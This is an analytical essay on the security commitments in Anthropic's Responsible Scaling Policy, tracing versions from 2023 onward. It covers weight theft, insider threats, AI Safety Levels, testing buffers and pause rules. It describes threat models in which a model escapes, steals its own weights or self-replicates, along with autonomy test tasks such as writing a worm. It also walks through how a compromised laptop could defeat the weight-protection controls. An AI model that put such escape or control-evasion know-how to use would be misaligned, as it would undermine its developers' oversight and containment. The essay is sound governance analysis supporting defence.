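# Security commitments in Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy

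## The 2023 policy and the place of security in it

The Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for how Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models, will handle the most severe risks from its AI systems. Version 1.0, the 22-page 2023 policy, took effect on 19 September 2023. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its analysis of a later version, that Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind. Under the policy, the more dangerous a model's abilities, the stronger the safeguards Anthropic must have ready before it trains the model further or lets anyone use it.

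Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes version 3.0, of February 2026, as a "comprehensive rewrite". The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

Anthropic (2023) limited the commitments in its original policy to catastrophic risks. It defined these as large-scale devastation, on the order of "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", that an AI model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it. In a footnote, Anthropic added that the worst cases could be far larger, and it excluded broader social processes in which AI plays only an indirect part. It left misinformation, bias and customer privacy to other work. The policy addressed two sources of catastrophe: people who deliberately use a model to do large-scale harm, and models that become autonomous enough to spread and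 act against their designers' intentions. Theft could lead to either, since a thief could misuse a model or carelessly fail to contain it.

### Why a stolen copy matters

A language model's abilities are in its weights, the numbers (billions of them, in a large model) that training adjusts. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing, but the result is a set of files, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. An ordinary customer sends requests to a company's servers, and the company can filter the requests, log them or close the account. It has none of these controls over someone who runs a stolen copy on their own machines, and it cannot recall the copy.

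The thief can also change the model. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, for instance through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers guide further training, or through Anthropic's constitutional method, in which a written set of principles replaces much of that human judgement. Both methods adjust the model's weights, and a thief who has the weights can adjust them again through further training, called fine-tuning. Anthropic wrote that fine-tuning could "almost certainly" strip out such safeguards for less than 1% of the model's total training cost.

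A model's refusals are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous it would be if stolen, so Anthropic chose to classify models by their "underlying knowledge and abilities", whether or not their safety features would stop them from helping. A model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon belongs in the more dangerous class even if the version on sale always refuses. The same holds if the ability appears partway through training, before the developer has added any safety training.

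The tests of a model's abilities also had to account for theft. A commercial model may refuse a dangerous question that it could answer, and Anthropic listed such refusals as a source of false negatives that its staff must work to avoid. It also committed to testing models with close to its best techniques for drawing out their abilities, because weaker testing would underestimate what a malicious person could get from a stolen copy.

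The 1% figure is the weak point in this argument. It stands in for the effort a thief would make, but Anthropic did not explain how it arrived at the figure, and a thief who had paid nothing for the original training might well be willing to spend more. Anthropic dropped the figure in version 2.0, released in October 2024. According to the changelog in the current policy, that version required testing to match the efforts Anthropic expects from potential adversaries. The new standard is closer to the purpose of the testing but less precise.

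### The safety levels

Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for work with dangerous biological materials. Each ASL pairs a degree of dangerous capability with the safeguards it requires, and each level adds to the safeguards of the one below. Anthropic explained in a footnote that, strictly speaking, "ASL-3" refers to a set of safeguards, and "ASL-3 model" is shorthand for a model whose capabilities require them.

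The comparison with biology fails at the highest levels, because the top biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, while the higher ASLs cover systems that nobody had built in 2023. Anthropic compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it". It defined only the levels it expected to need soon, and promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

ASL-1 covers systems that obviously pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018. ASL-2, the level that applied at the time, covers models that show early signs of dangerous capability but do not yet pose a real risk of catastrophe. Such a model might supply information relevant to a biological weapon, for example, but add little to what a search engine would find. Or it might supply information that is hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to be useful. Anthropic judged that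 Claude 2, then its leading model, fitted the first description and sometimes the second, and believed that the same was probably true of its competitors' best models. It also thought there was "a real risk" that the next generation would qualify for ASL-3.

A model reaches ASL-3 in either of two ways, immediately or after the 1% of extra work described above.

The first is misuse, where access to the model would substantially increase the risk that somebody deliberately causes a catastrophe, because it puts capabilities in more hands, lowers the cost of an attack or opens up new methods. The baseline for comparison is a world with search engines and textbooks but without other companies' language models, since otherwise each developer could point to its rivals' dangerous products to excuse its own. Improved defences do count, so a model could in principle drop from ASL-3 back to ASL-2 if,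 for example, protection against biological attack got better.

The second is autonomy, meaning that the model shows early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Anthropic set the threshold at passing at least half of a set of tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The policy's five sample tasks include setting up a counterfeit of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys, and writing a worm that spreads to machines with almost no defenses.

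The autonomy criterion was much more developed than the misuse criterion. Outsiders could read the sample tasks and the pass mark for autonomy, but there was no equivalent for misuse. Anthropic instead described a procedure, which it said it would apply first to biological weapons. It would identify the threats, then the capabilities that would make them substantially worse, then measurable signs of those capabilities. It acknowledged that experts disagreed about every one of these steps. Yet the misuse criterion proved more durable. By October 2024 Anthropic had concluded that autonomy at the level it first considered would not require ASL-3 safeguards, and, according to its changelog, it made that threshold only a checkpoint for further testing.

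### Containment and deployment

Each level has two kinds of safeguards. Deployment measures address the risks of using a model, and Anthropic had to have them in place before anyone inside or outside the company used it. Containment measures address the risks of "merely possessing" a powerful model, chiefly that someone steals it or that it escapes by itself. These measures governed whether Anthropic could train the model and keep its weights.

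Employees can create both deployment and containment risks. An employee who asks an internal copy of the model for help with a weapon creates a deployment risk, which Anthropic addressed by logging and automatically monitoring internal use. An employee who steals the weights creates a containment risk. If Anthropic published the weights of an ASL-3 model, it would lose control of them, but the release would count as deployment, and the model would first have to pass testing by experts trying to make it cause harm. Anthropic remarked that this test might be impossible to pass because fine-tuning removes safeguards so easily. Theft would give the thief much the same access as publication without any prior test, so only containment measures guard against it.

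At ASL-2 the case for containment is modest, because Anthropic did not believe that possessing the models of 2023 posed a significant risk of catastrophe. It still promised to protect their weights as "core intellectual property", in line with its earlier commitments, and to keep testing for signs of ASL-3.

Security takes up nearly all of containment at ASL-3 because Anthropic saw theft, rather than escape, as the main way a model might get out. It thought an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to get past even simple measures meant to stop it from stealing its own weights, and unlikely to survive for long in the outside world if it did. Theft by a malicious or careless person, however, would carry a significant risk of catastrophic misuse, along with a small risk that later improvements in technique would enable the model to survive and spread after all.

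The policy then lists three containment measures. The first is security for the model's weights and code. The second is internal compartmentalisation, which limits knowledge of training techniques and settings to staff who need it, so that leaked know-how does not help someone else build a comparable model. The third, the only one that is not a security measure, requires Anthropic to define ASL-4 and test for signs of it.

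The claim that the model will not escape is the step most open to doubt, because it was a forecast about systems that did not yet exist and Anthropic gave no separate test for it. Treating escape as negligible is also in some tension with defining ASL-3 partly by early signs of self-replication, although the sample tasks point to a low bar. In one, a worm only has to spread to machines with passwords about as weak as "password". Anthropic did not expect the assumption to hold for long. Its tentative sketch of ASL-4 called for security that could withstand state-level thieves who have help from many employees "and the model itself".

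### Where security appears in the document

A reader who wants to know what Anthropic promised about security has to look in three places, which differ a good deal in detail.

| Place | On ASL-2 | On ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary table, page 4 | One line, on opportunistic attackers | The standard of protection in one sentence, plus a line on compartmentalisation |
| Containment sections, pages 5 and 7–8 | Weights as core intellectual property, with a few examples of measures | The argument from theft, the standard again, and the promise to meet it before training |
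| Appendix, pages 21–22 | Six groups of measures | Eight more groups, on top of the first six |

The summary table states the security objective and the kind of attacker it addresses. The containment sections explain the reasons for the objective and make it a condition on training. Almost all the practical measures, such as access controls and supplier checks, are in the appendix, under what Anthropic called "security themes".

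The containment section and the appendix differ slightly on how complete the list of security measures is. In the ASL-3 containment section, Anthropic referred readers to the appendix for "the full set of security measures" it was committing to. In the appendix, it described the list as a high-level preview and said that a more comprehensive one, with further components, would follow. The second description fits the text better, because many entries name an area of good practice and a few techniques without specifying how much is enough.

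Directly below the summary table, Anthropic singled out two commitments as the most significant in the near term. They were a high standard of security for ASL-3 containment and a promise not to deploy any ASL-3 model until thorough expert testing found no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic expected both to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might begin to matter within a year or two.

### Where the commitments came from

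Part of the security content predates the policy. In July 2023, Anthropic and other AI companies made voluntary commitments with the White House. The ASL-2 commitment to treat model weights as core intellectual property, with regard to both cybersecurity and insider threats, repeats one of them. Anthropic described the policy's security themes as a superset of those commitments. The last page of the appendix also links to Anthropic's post "Frontier Model Security". Anthropic acknowledged that it had already committed to many of the ASL-2 measures, so the newer and more demanding promises are those at ASL-3.

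The framework around the security commitments owes most to ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. ARC Evals was developing the general idea of a responsible scaling policy with the researcher Paul Christiano, and Anthropic thanked it for "substantial advice and collaboration". Anthropic drew up the lists of security measures in consultation with specialists who were writing a report on securing model weights, including Sella Nevo of RAND, an American research institute, and Dan Lahav of the security firm Pattern Labs. The report had not yet come out in September 2023, and Anthropic tied its own fuller lists of ASL-2 and ASL-3 measures to the report's publication.

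## What Anthropic promised to do against theft and insiders

### The attackers

At ASL-2, Anthropic promised to defend its models' weights and code against opportunistic attackers. It did not define the term. In security, it usually means people who look for any easy target, for instance by scanning the internet for servers with a known flaw, and move on when they find none.

The ASL-3 promise was much more ambitious. Non-state attackers should be "unlikely to be able to steal model weights", and advanced attackers such as states should be unable to steal them "without significant expense". Anthropic therefore promised only to make theft expensive for a determined state, not to prevent it.

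In a footnote, Anthropic defined non-state attackers to include both persistent attackers, who keep working on one target, and opportunistic ones. It gave hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial espionage as examples, and excluded about ten unnamed non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. Including industrial espionage makes the standard demanding, because a rival company can hire specialists, spend months on an attack and try to recruit an insider. But a rival backed by an intelligence service might be excluded, and then presumably only the promise about expense would apply.

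The footnote is in the definition of dangerous capabilities, not the list of security measures. Anthropic expected AI to raise the risk of catastrophe first by helping non-state attackers, and it designed ASL-3 security to stop the same attackers. A state with its own weapons laboratories would gain less from an ASL-3 model, so Anthropic left measures against states and the ten groups largely to higher levels. These priorities are sensible, but they assume that whoever steals the model will also be the one to use it. A state that stole the weights could pass them to an armed group it sponsors or lose them to another thief, and Anthropic did not discuss either case.

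In the appendix, Anthropic described the second part of the promise more weakly, as "some defense against state-level attackers", which almost any precaution would provide. "Significant expense" is also vague, but it at least implies that a cheap theft by a state would show that Anthropic had fallen short. Anthropic did not say which wording prevails, but the stronger one has more support because it appears in both the summary table and the section that sets out the ASL-3 commitments.

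### The measures

The appendix's lists for ASL-2 and ASL-3 do not line up neatly. Rearranged by function, they look like this:

| Function | ASL-2 | What ASL-3 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Regular reviews of vendors and suppliers; frequent software updates | An inventory of all software components; signed builds; hardware from security-minded manufacturers |
| Storage of weights | Storage only on approved, restricted systems; rules on copies | Central storage; access through managed interfaces instead of direct downloads |
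| Segmentation | Isolated systems; access only from approved devices | A high degree of isolation across the whole organisation; limits on third-party services |
| Physical security | Visitor logs; restricted access; security keys for highly sensitive work | Sweeps of the premises; servers and devices hardened against attack |
| Monitoring | Standard monitoring software; a watch for attempts to copy the model through its answers | Searches for intruders already inside; limits on use per set of credentials |
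| Testing | External reviews; drills; rewards for reporting flaws | Penetration tests; a dedicated red team; honeypots |
| Insiders | Access by job role; security training; a detection programme | Multi-party control; devices that run only allowed software; need-to-know limits on training techniques |

Supply-chain security guards against attackers who get in through something the company buys or downloads. A modern AI system depends on many software components written by outsiders, and a malicious change to one can reach the company as a routine update. At ASL-3, Anthropic promised to track every component it used in development and deployment, and to adhere to specifications "like SSDF and SLSA". SSDF, the Secure Software Development Framework, is a set of recommended practices from the US standards agency NIST. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry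 scheme for proving where software came from and how it was built.

Signed builds are the most concrete part of this. A protected system turns source code into a finished program and signs it cryptographically, and the company's servers refuse to run anything without a valid signature. This check catches a different program swapped in afterwards, but not source code corrupted beforehand, because the build system will sign the corrupted version. That risk is one reason for the inventory and the secure build process. Anthropic wrote that these measures must provide "tamper-proof infrastructure", which none of them can guarantee. It did not say which of SLSA's several levels it would meet.

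The storage rules matter most for ordinary theft. At ASL-2, Anthropic promised strict rules on copies of the weights and confined them to approved systems, but staff could presumably still handle the files. At ASL-3, access to the weights "should be indirect, via managed interfaces rather than direct downloads". A researcher would send a task to a service that runs the model and get back the results, while the weights stayed in place. Storing the weights centrally leaves fewer places to guard, but anyone who breaks into the central store or the interface has more to gain.

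Segmentation divides a company's systems so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the others. The ASL-2 list mentions zero trust architecture, which Anthropic tied to approved devices. Under this approach, a system checks each request for access, even if it comes from inside the company's own network. For ASL-3, Anthropic called for segmentation "to a high threshold" throughout the organisation, but did not say how high, and suggested barring outside services from direct access to the weights.

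Anthropic's physical security commitments went from tracking visitors to sweeping the premises for intrusions, which would include hidden listening devices. The sweeps are the measure most obviously suited to countering professional spies, since opportunistic thieves seldom plant listening devices. Anthropic also promised to harden servers and devices against attack.

Even at ASL-2, Anthropic promised to watch for distillation attacks, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. The second model can reproduce part of the first model's ability without anyone stealing the weights. At ASL-3, Anthropic added a limit on the number of inferences, or runs of the model, for each set of credentials, so that one stolen account could not extract answers indefinitely. It also promised compromise assessments, in which investigators look for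 signs that an intruder has already broken in, and automated and manual blocking of malicious queries.

The remaining measures test whether the others work. At ASL-2, Anthropic relied on external reviews and on certifications such as SOC 2, an American auditing standard for how companies protect data. At ASL-3, it added penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in with the company's permission. It also added a permanent red team, made up of staff who play the attacker and have continuing access to the company's designs and code. Honeypots are decoys, such as a file that looks like model weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open one, so any attempt strongly suggests an intruder or a dishonest employee.

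### Insiders

Many of these defences are designed to stop a thief who starts outside the company. An employee who works with the weights every day has already passed the building and network checks, and so has an attacker who takes over that employee's account.

At ASL-2, Anthropic promised to limit access to the model weights to people whose jobs required it, to set up a "robust insider threat detection program", and to keep the weights in a secure environment to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release. Limiting access by job role reduces the number of people who could steal the weights. To prevent theft by those who still have access, the ASL-2 measures depend on training, rules about copies, and noticing suspicious behaviour in time.

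The central addition at ASL-3 is multi-party control, which means no one can carry out a sensitive action alone. A dishonest employee would need an accomplice or a careless colleague. Anthropic also promised to encourage staff to report risks and to tell them that it monitors their interactions with the weights. The monitoring may reveal some thefts, and telling staff about it may deter others. The red team's tests would have to include insider threats.

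Hardened devices help protect against attacks in which an employee is the victim. Anthropic said that "endpoints", meaning laptops and other devices that people use to reach the company's systems, should run only allowed software. This restriction also blocks new malware, which ordinary antivirus programs can miss because they look for software known to be harmful.

The compartmentalisation required at ASL-3 protects knowledge rather than files. It covers training techniques and hyperparameters, which are the settings for a training run, such as how strongly each batch of data changes the model. Good hyperparameters can be expensive to find. An employee can take this knowledge to a competitor without copying anything, and access controls can't remove it once the employee has learned it. Anthropic had taken a first step by classifying its proprietary data, but it described full compartmentalisation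 of access to code as "a goal prior to ASL-3", which is weaker than the summary table's unqualified instruction to implement internal compartmentalisation.

### A compromised laptop

To see how the two levels differ, suppose a researcher opens a malicious attachment and an outside criminal gains control of the researcher's laptop and logged-in accounts.

At ASL-2, security training might have stopped the researcher from opening the attachment, or a recent software update might have closed the flaw it exploited. If neither did, the check for approved devices would not stop the criminal, who is using an approved device. Disk encryption protects lost or stolen laptops, but the researcher has already unlocked this one. If the researcher's job does not require access to the weights, the criminal cannot reach them from this account and has to break into another part of the segmented network. If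 it does, the criminal has the same access as the researcher. The rules on copying may then prevent a theft if technical controls enforce them. Otherwise, Anthropic has to detect the criminal before the transfer is complete.

At ASL-3, the malicious program should fail to start because it is not on the list of allowed software. A skilled attacker might get around this by misusing a program that is on the list. But the researcher's account can no longer download the weights, only send tasks to the model, and a sensitive action such as exporting the weights would need a second person's approval. Searching for another route risks touching a honeypot. The criminal could still query the model up to the limit for the researcher's credentials, and read any training secrets the researcher was allowed to see.

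Theft at ASL-3 therefore requires several failures, while at ASL-2 compromising one well-chosen person might be enough. The extra controls also have weak points. Colleagues who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them, and the administrators who run the managed interface become the obvious next targets.

Anthropic came to regard this sort of attack as the main danger. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a progress report from May 2024, it said its planning assumed that "insider device compromise is our highest risk vector". The company was building a system that gave employees only temporary access, with only the permissions they needed, after more than one person had authorised it. The time limit, which is not in the 2023 policy, would help in the case of the laptop, because a criminal who took over the account while the researcher had no current permission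 would have no permissions to use.

Anthropic reported that ASL-3 security would change every aspect of employees' daily work, but that staff had responded well to multi-party control because they were already used to reviewing one another's work. The report is evidence that Anthropic was acting on the insider commitments eight months after making them, but not that the controls worked. Anthropic also presented the ranking of risks as an assumption and gave no data on attempted thefts.

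### How much the wording commits Anthropic to

In the appendix, Anthropic introduced both lists with the words "We commit to the following security themes". Because a theme is just an area to pay attention to, it is hard to say when a company has broken a commitment to one. Some entries, such as the one on direct downloads, are specific enough to check, but others, such as the requirement that cloud networks follow "secure design patterns", could apply to almost any competent company.

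Anthropic used both "must" and "should" in the appendix without explaining the difference. In technical standards, "must" normally marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Anthropic used "must" for central storage and limits on inferences, but "should" for indirect access, multi-party control and hardened devices. Read strictly, the three controls that do most to stop the theft from the laptop would be only recommendations. Anthropic probably used the two words loosely, since it said it was committing to the whole list, but a company looking for a way out could point to the distinction.

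The objective is hard to measure because it gives no probability or time period for "unlikely" and no sum for "significant expense". Most people would call both a 10% chance of theft each year and a 1% chance over a model's whole life unlikely, but the first amounts to about a 41% chance over five years. Similarly, an operation that would strain a small state's budget might be a minor item in a large one's. Anthropic also promised "measures designed to" achieve these results, so it could argue that it had kept its promise even if a theft succeeded.

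Anthropic also did not define "insider". The term clearly covers employees, but it may or may not cover contractors, visiting researchers and the staff of cloud companies that store the weights. The last group later became the subject of a dispute. The footnote on attackers lists kinds of outside group and omits the employee who acts alone, so it does not settle who counts as an insider. The fuller list of measures that Anthropic promised could have clarified some of these points.

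### The rewrite of October 2024

Version 2.0 of the policy described the attackers better but removed much of the detail about measures. Anthropic now promised that ASL-3 security would leave it "highly protected" against most attackers' attempts to steal weights. It listed these attackers as politically motivated hackers, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

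The policy explicitly excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through a new method of attack or by compromising an insider. It also still excluded about ten state-backed groups, now described as able to build new attacks on zero-day flaws (those the software's maker does not yet know about). In a footnote, Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk" but not the risk from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

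Version 2.0 plainly covered an employee acting alone, which settled one of the questions the 2023 policy had left open. But for states that deliberately target the company, it dropped the 2023 promise that a state could not steal the weights without significant expense. Anthropic presented the change as a clarification, though on this point it narrowed the promise. The company justified this by saying that further testing should confirm that an ASL-3 model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm.

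The ASL-3 measures changed more. Anthropic replaced the appendix's eight groups with four requirements, which it called "less prescriptive" and "more outcome-focused". These required it to model the threats, follow recognised security frameworks, plan audits, and account for systems that other companies run. The text no longer included multi-party control, the ban on direct downloads, the limits on inferences or the need-to-know rule for training techniques. Anthropic kept honeypots, now called "intruder deception techniques", in a list of things it expected to do. It also added an expectation about the share of staff in security work and another that independent experts would test its defences.

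By contrast, Anthropic kept the ASL-2 list almost word for word. It removed only the item on monitoring for distillation attacks, reasoning that models at this level had not yet reached dangerous capabilities. This left the lower standard more concrete in some respects than the higher one.

SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, objected that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with vague descriptions, for both its capability tests and its safeguards. It said Anthropic now stated what its safeguards were supposed to achieve and asked the public to trust that it would later show they achieved it. SaferAI argued that a company's commitments should instead become more specific as it gains experience. A participant in the online discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* also complained that "practically nothing is predefined", including the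 safeguards.

The complaint is partly right about security. Under the original policy, anyone with access to Anthropic's systems could have checked whether a single employee was able to download the weights, and the new text included no test that simple. But SaferAI overstated how precise the original was, since most of its measures named a theme without setting a level. Others replied that version 2.0 was clearer about what mattered most, which was whom Anthropic had to defend against and how it had to show that its defences were adequate.

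Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, at first found the new security standard too vague to be reassuring. He then changed his mind, concluding that nobody knew in advance which protections would be best, so a company that committed to particular ones would waste resources. He added that a strong version of the more general approach would need outside auditors.

Anthropic had made much the same case in May 2024, when it proposed to state the goal of defending against non-state actors without specifying the controls in advance. It meant to pair that goal with detailed internal lists of controls, review by disinterested experts and approval by the board. Time-limited access supports the argument, because Anthropic found it useful and the 2023 list had not mentioned it. But this does not explain why Anthropic had to remove multi-party control from the text, when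 it was putting that control into practice and had reported that its staff liked it. Anthropic could have kept a short list of minimum measures and added to it as needed.

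## How security was made a condition of training

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set a deadline for the ASL-3 security standard by tying it to training. Anthropic had to have the containment measures in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, and had to stop training if it did not. Deployment measures were due only later, so if Anthropic had finished its security work but not its defences against misuse, it could train and store an ASL-3 model but not use it.

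Nobody knows for certain before a training run whether it will produce an ASL-3 model. Anthropic promised to forecast each model's abilities, but only to inform its executives and board. Under the binding rule, ASL-3 training started when a model triggered the ASL-3 tests, so the rule could work only if Anthropic ran the tests early enough.

### The testing schedule

Anthropic promised to test its models whenever effective compute rose fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so if a new technique gets the same result from half the compute, a run that uses it counts as twice as large. Anthropic also promised to test every three months, because engineers keep improving finished models through fine-tuning and better tools, which can happen without a new training run to trigger a test.

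A model could still become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic designed the tests to trigger early. It aimed for a 6x safety buffer, meaning that reaching the level of real concern would take six times as much effective compute as triggering the test.

Suppose Anthropic tests a model at 1 unit of effective compute and finds no warning signs. The model reaches the trigger level at 1.1 units, just too late for that test, and the next test comes at 4. With a 6x buffer, the dangerous level is at 6 × 1.1 = 6.6 units, so the test still comes in time. It also leaves 2.6 units to spare, and Anthropic needs some of that margin because it planned to go on training while the tests ran. (Only the 4x and the 6x are Anthropic's figures.)

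The table shows what happens if one of the assumptions is wrong.

| Assumption | Trigger level | Test that catches the model | Dangerous level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buffer is 6x, as intended | 1.1 | 4 | 6.6 | The test comes 2.6 units before the danger |
| The buffer is really 3x | 1.1 | 4 | 3.3 | The test comes 0.7 units too late |
| The buffer is 6x, but weak testing hides the ability until 4.5 | 1.1 | 16 | 6.6 | The test comes 9.4 units too late |

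A model might reach the trigger level immediately after a test, so the schedule is reliable only if the true buffer is larger than 4x. Weak testing can do more damage than a small buffer, because if a test misses the signs, the next one comes only after compute has quadrupled again.

Anthropic gave little reason to believe that the buffer was 6x. It said that, to create the buffer, it had set the pass mark for autonomy at half the tasks, but it did not show how passing half the tasks related to a sixfold difference in compute. It planned to track effective compute through general measures, such as how well a model predicts text, but a model's skill at a particular dangerous task may not improve at the same rate.

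Anthropic dropped the 6x figure in version 2.0, explaining in its changelog that the science of testing was not mature enough to say exactly how large a buffer it needed. It also lengthened the three-month interval to six months, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly. More thorough testing makes the error in the last row of the table less likely, but improvements to a finished model can go unexamined for longer under the longer interval.

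### What happened after a test triggered

If a model triggered an ASL-3 test and the containment measures were ready, Anthropic only had to make sure they were active before it continued training. If they were not ready, it had to pause training and analyse how dangerous the model was.

If the analysis showed that the test was too cautious, with a buffer larger than 6x, and that the model was not close to ASL-3, Anthropic could write new tests, but it had to amend the policy before resuming training. If the model was close to ASL-3, training had to stay paused until the containment measures were in place.

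If the model had already passed the ASL-3 threshold, Anthropic had to lock down access to the weights immediately. Senior staff, including the chief executive and the head of information security, would then decide whether the danger justified deleting the weights. Afterwards Anthropic would investigate what had gone wrong and change the policy to make a repeat less likely.

If Anthropic discovered that a model already on sale was more capable than its tests had shown, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected that, because of the buffer, it would usually not have to withdraw the model altogether.

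The finding that a test was too cautious is the one most open to wishful thinking, because Anthropic's own staff would make the judgement while an expensive training run was paused. The need to amend the policy would at least make the decision visible. The lockdown applies when Anthropic has an ASL-3 model without ASL-3 security, so the company would have to improvise the protection it had failed to prepare. Deleting the model is the only sure way to prevent its theft, but Anthropic set no criterion for deletion.

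Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. Its partners would keep their access to existing models during it. This made the commitment more credible, since a company is unlikely to begin a pause that would bankrupt it.

### Ways out

Anthropic could change the policy, including the pause rule, if its board approved the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors. The trustees could not veto changes. Anthropic had to publish a change before acting on it, and said it expected most changes to be small.

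Anthropic could also loosen its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. The clause did not cover an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards.

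Anthropic later widened the exception. As GovAI notes, the second version of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. In a competitive industry, this is much more likely than the emergency described in 2023.

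Even in 2023, amending the policy was easier than invoking its emergency exception, because an amendment required no emergency. The pause rule was therefore binding only as long as the board wanted to keep it.

### Whether the policy required a pause

The 2023 policy required Anthropic to pause training if a model triggered the tests before the containment measures were ready. One sentence suggests a weaker commitment than the testing protocol does. In it, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to scale outran its safety measures. Read alone, the "and/or" would allow the company to continue training as long as it delayed the release. But the policy set separate conditions for training and deployment, and in its list of commitments Anthropic also wrote, without an alternative, "We commit to pause training".

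It is unclear whether the rule would ever have halted training for long. The ASL-3 containment measures were mostly security controls, which a company can introduce whenever it is willing to pay for them. Once they were in place, Anthropic could resume training even if tests had revealed alarming abilities, as long as there were no signs of ASL-4. On this view, the rule committed Anthropic to spending money on security rather than to pausing. But if a model's test results had required these measures six months before they were ready, Anthropic would have had to stop training for six months while its competitors continued. The threat of that delay gave the company a reason to begin the security work early.

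The promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model was harder to meet just by spending money. Anthropic dropped it in version 2.1, in March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities did not fall naturally into discrete levels. Instead, it promised to review all its capability thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

A wider criticism, which explicit pause conditions do not address, is that Anthropic set no limit on the probability of theft, or on the probability that a theft would lead to catastrophe. In industries such as nuclear power, engineers estimate the probability of a serious accident and compare it with a limit. Without such limits, Anthropic could have implemented every ASL-3 measure and resumed training while the remaining risk was still unacceptable, particularly since the standard left open the possibility that a state could steal the weights at significant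 expense.

Any estimate of the chance of theft would have been very uncertain in 2023, because nobody had experience of models this dangerous, but it would still have been useful. If security specialists had put the annual chance between 2% and 20%, for instance, Anthropic would have had to explain why that was low enough to continue.

### A later deadline

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic still described its policy as a promise not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, but the detailed procedure was weaker. Once a model was due for testing, Anthropic aimed to reach a decision within about a month. If it could not show that the model was safely below the threshold, it would start applying ASL-3 safeguards.

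If Anthropic could not apply the required safeguards immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve temporary measures that offered the same level of assurance. For example, they could have the weights stored on an isolated network. If no temporary measure was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights. Until the required safeguards were in place, it would not train another model at least as capable.

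The 2023 rule was meant to stop training before a model became dangerous. Version 2.0 no longer clearly required security before training. Anthropic could finish training the first model that needed ASL-3 security and secure it afterwards, and the pause in training applied to later models.

The new procedure was stricter in one respect, because Anthropic now promised to delete weights it could not protect, whereas before it had only promised to consider deleting them. But a model could spend a month or more under ASL-2 security while Anthropic tested it, and anyone who stole the weights during that time would still have them whatever Anthropic decided later.

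### The activation of ASL-3 in May 2025

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that the model needed the standard. Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor at some tasks related to chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that it needed stronger protection. After releasing the previous model, Anthropic had decided to prepare early so that the safeguards would be ready in time and it could learn from using them.

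Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls. The one it considered most experimental, which was not on the 2023 list, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are very large files, so a low limit gives staff time to notice a theft. At 10 megabits per second, for example, copying one terabyte would take more than nine days. Anthropic called this control preliminary and said it still had to reduce the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

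Anthropic's report shows that ASL-3 security was active by the time customers could use Opus 4. Anthropic tied the activation to the model's launch and did not say whether the measures were in place before training, as the 2023 rule would have required if the model triggered the tests. The report therefore does not show that Anthropic met the original deadline.

The standard had also become easier to meet. In version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that ASL-3 security had to protect against. It defined them as people who had continuing access to systems that process the weights, or who could request temporary access. The standard therefore did not cover theft by the employees best placed to steal the weights when Anthropic announced that it had implemented ASL-3 security.

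Anthropic argued that a biological catastrophe would most likely require many people to have access to an unguarded model. It thought a widely usable way around the model's safeguards was more likely to give them that access than theft, and that the few employees who could steal the weights made little difference to the risk. But a single employee who published the weights would give many people access. Multi-party control still provided some protection against such an employee, although the standard no longer required Anthropic to address that risk.

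### Evidence that the rule drove security work

In its 2026 review of the policy, Anthropic said it had worked as an "internal forcing function", making safeguards a requirement for launching and training models. The achievement it described in detail was better filters for dangerous requests and answers, which are a deployment measure. It also said that implementing ASL-3 as a whole had proved feasible at reasonable cost. The review is Anthropic's judgement of its own policy, and it supports the claim about security less than the claim about misuse.

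Anthropic's staffing figures do not show it devoting a growing share of its workforce to security as ASL-3 approached. In its progress report of May 2024, Anthropic said that about 8% of its employees worked on security or related areas. Version 2.0 of the policy set an expectation of roughly 5–10%, and a year after the progress report Anthropic gave the share as 5.2%. The number of security staff may still have risen, because the company was growing, and the two counts may have used different definitions.

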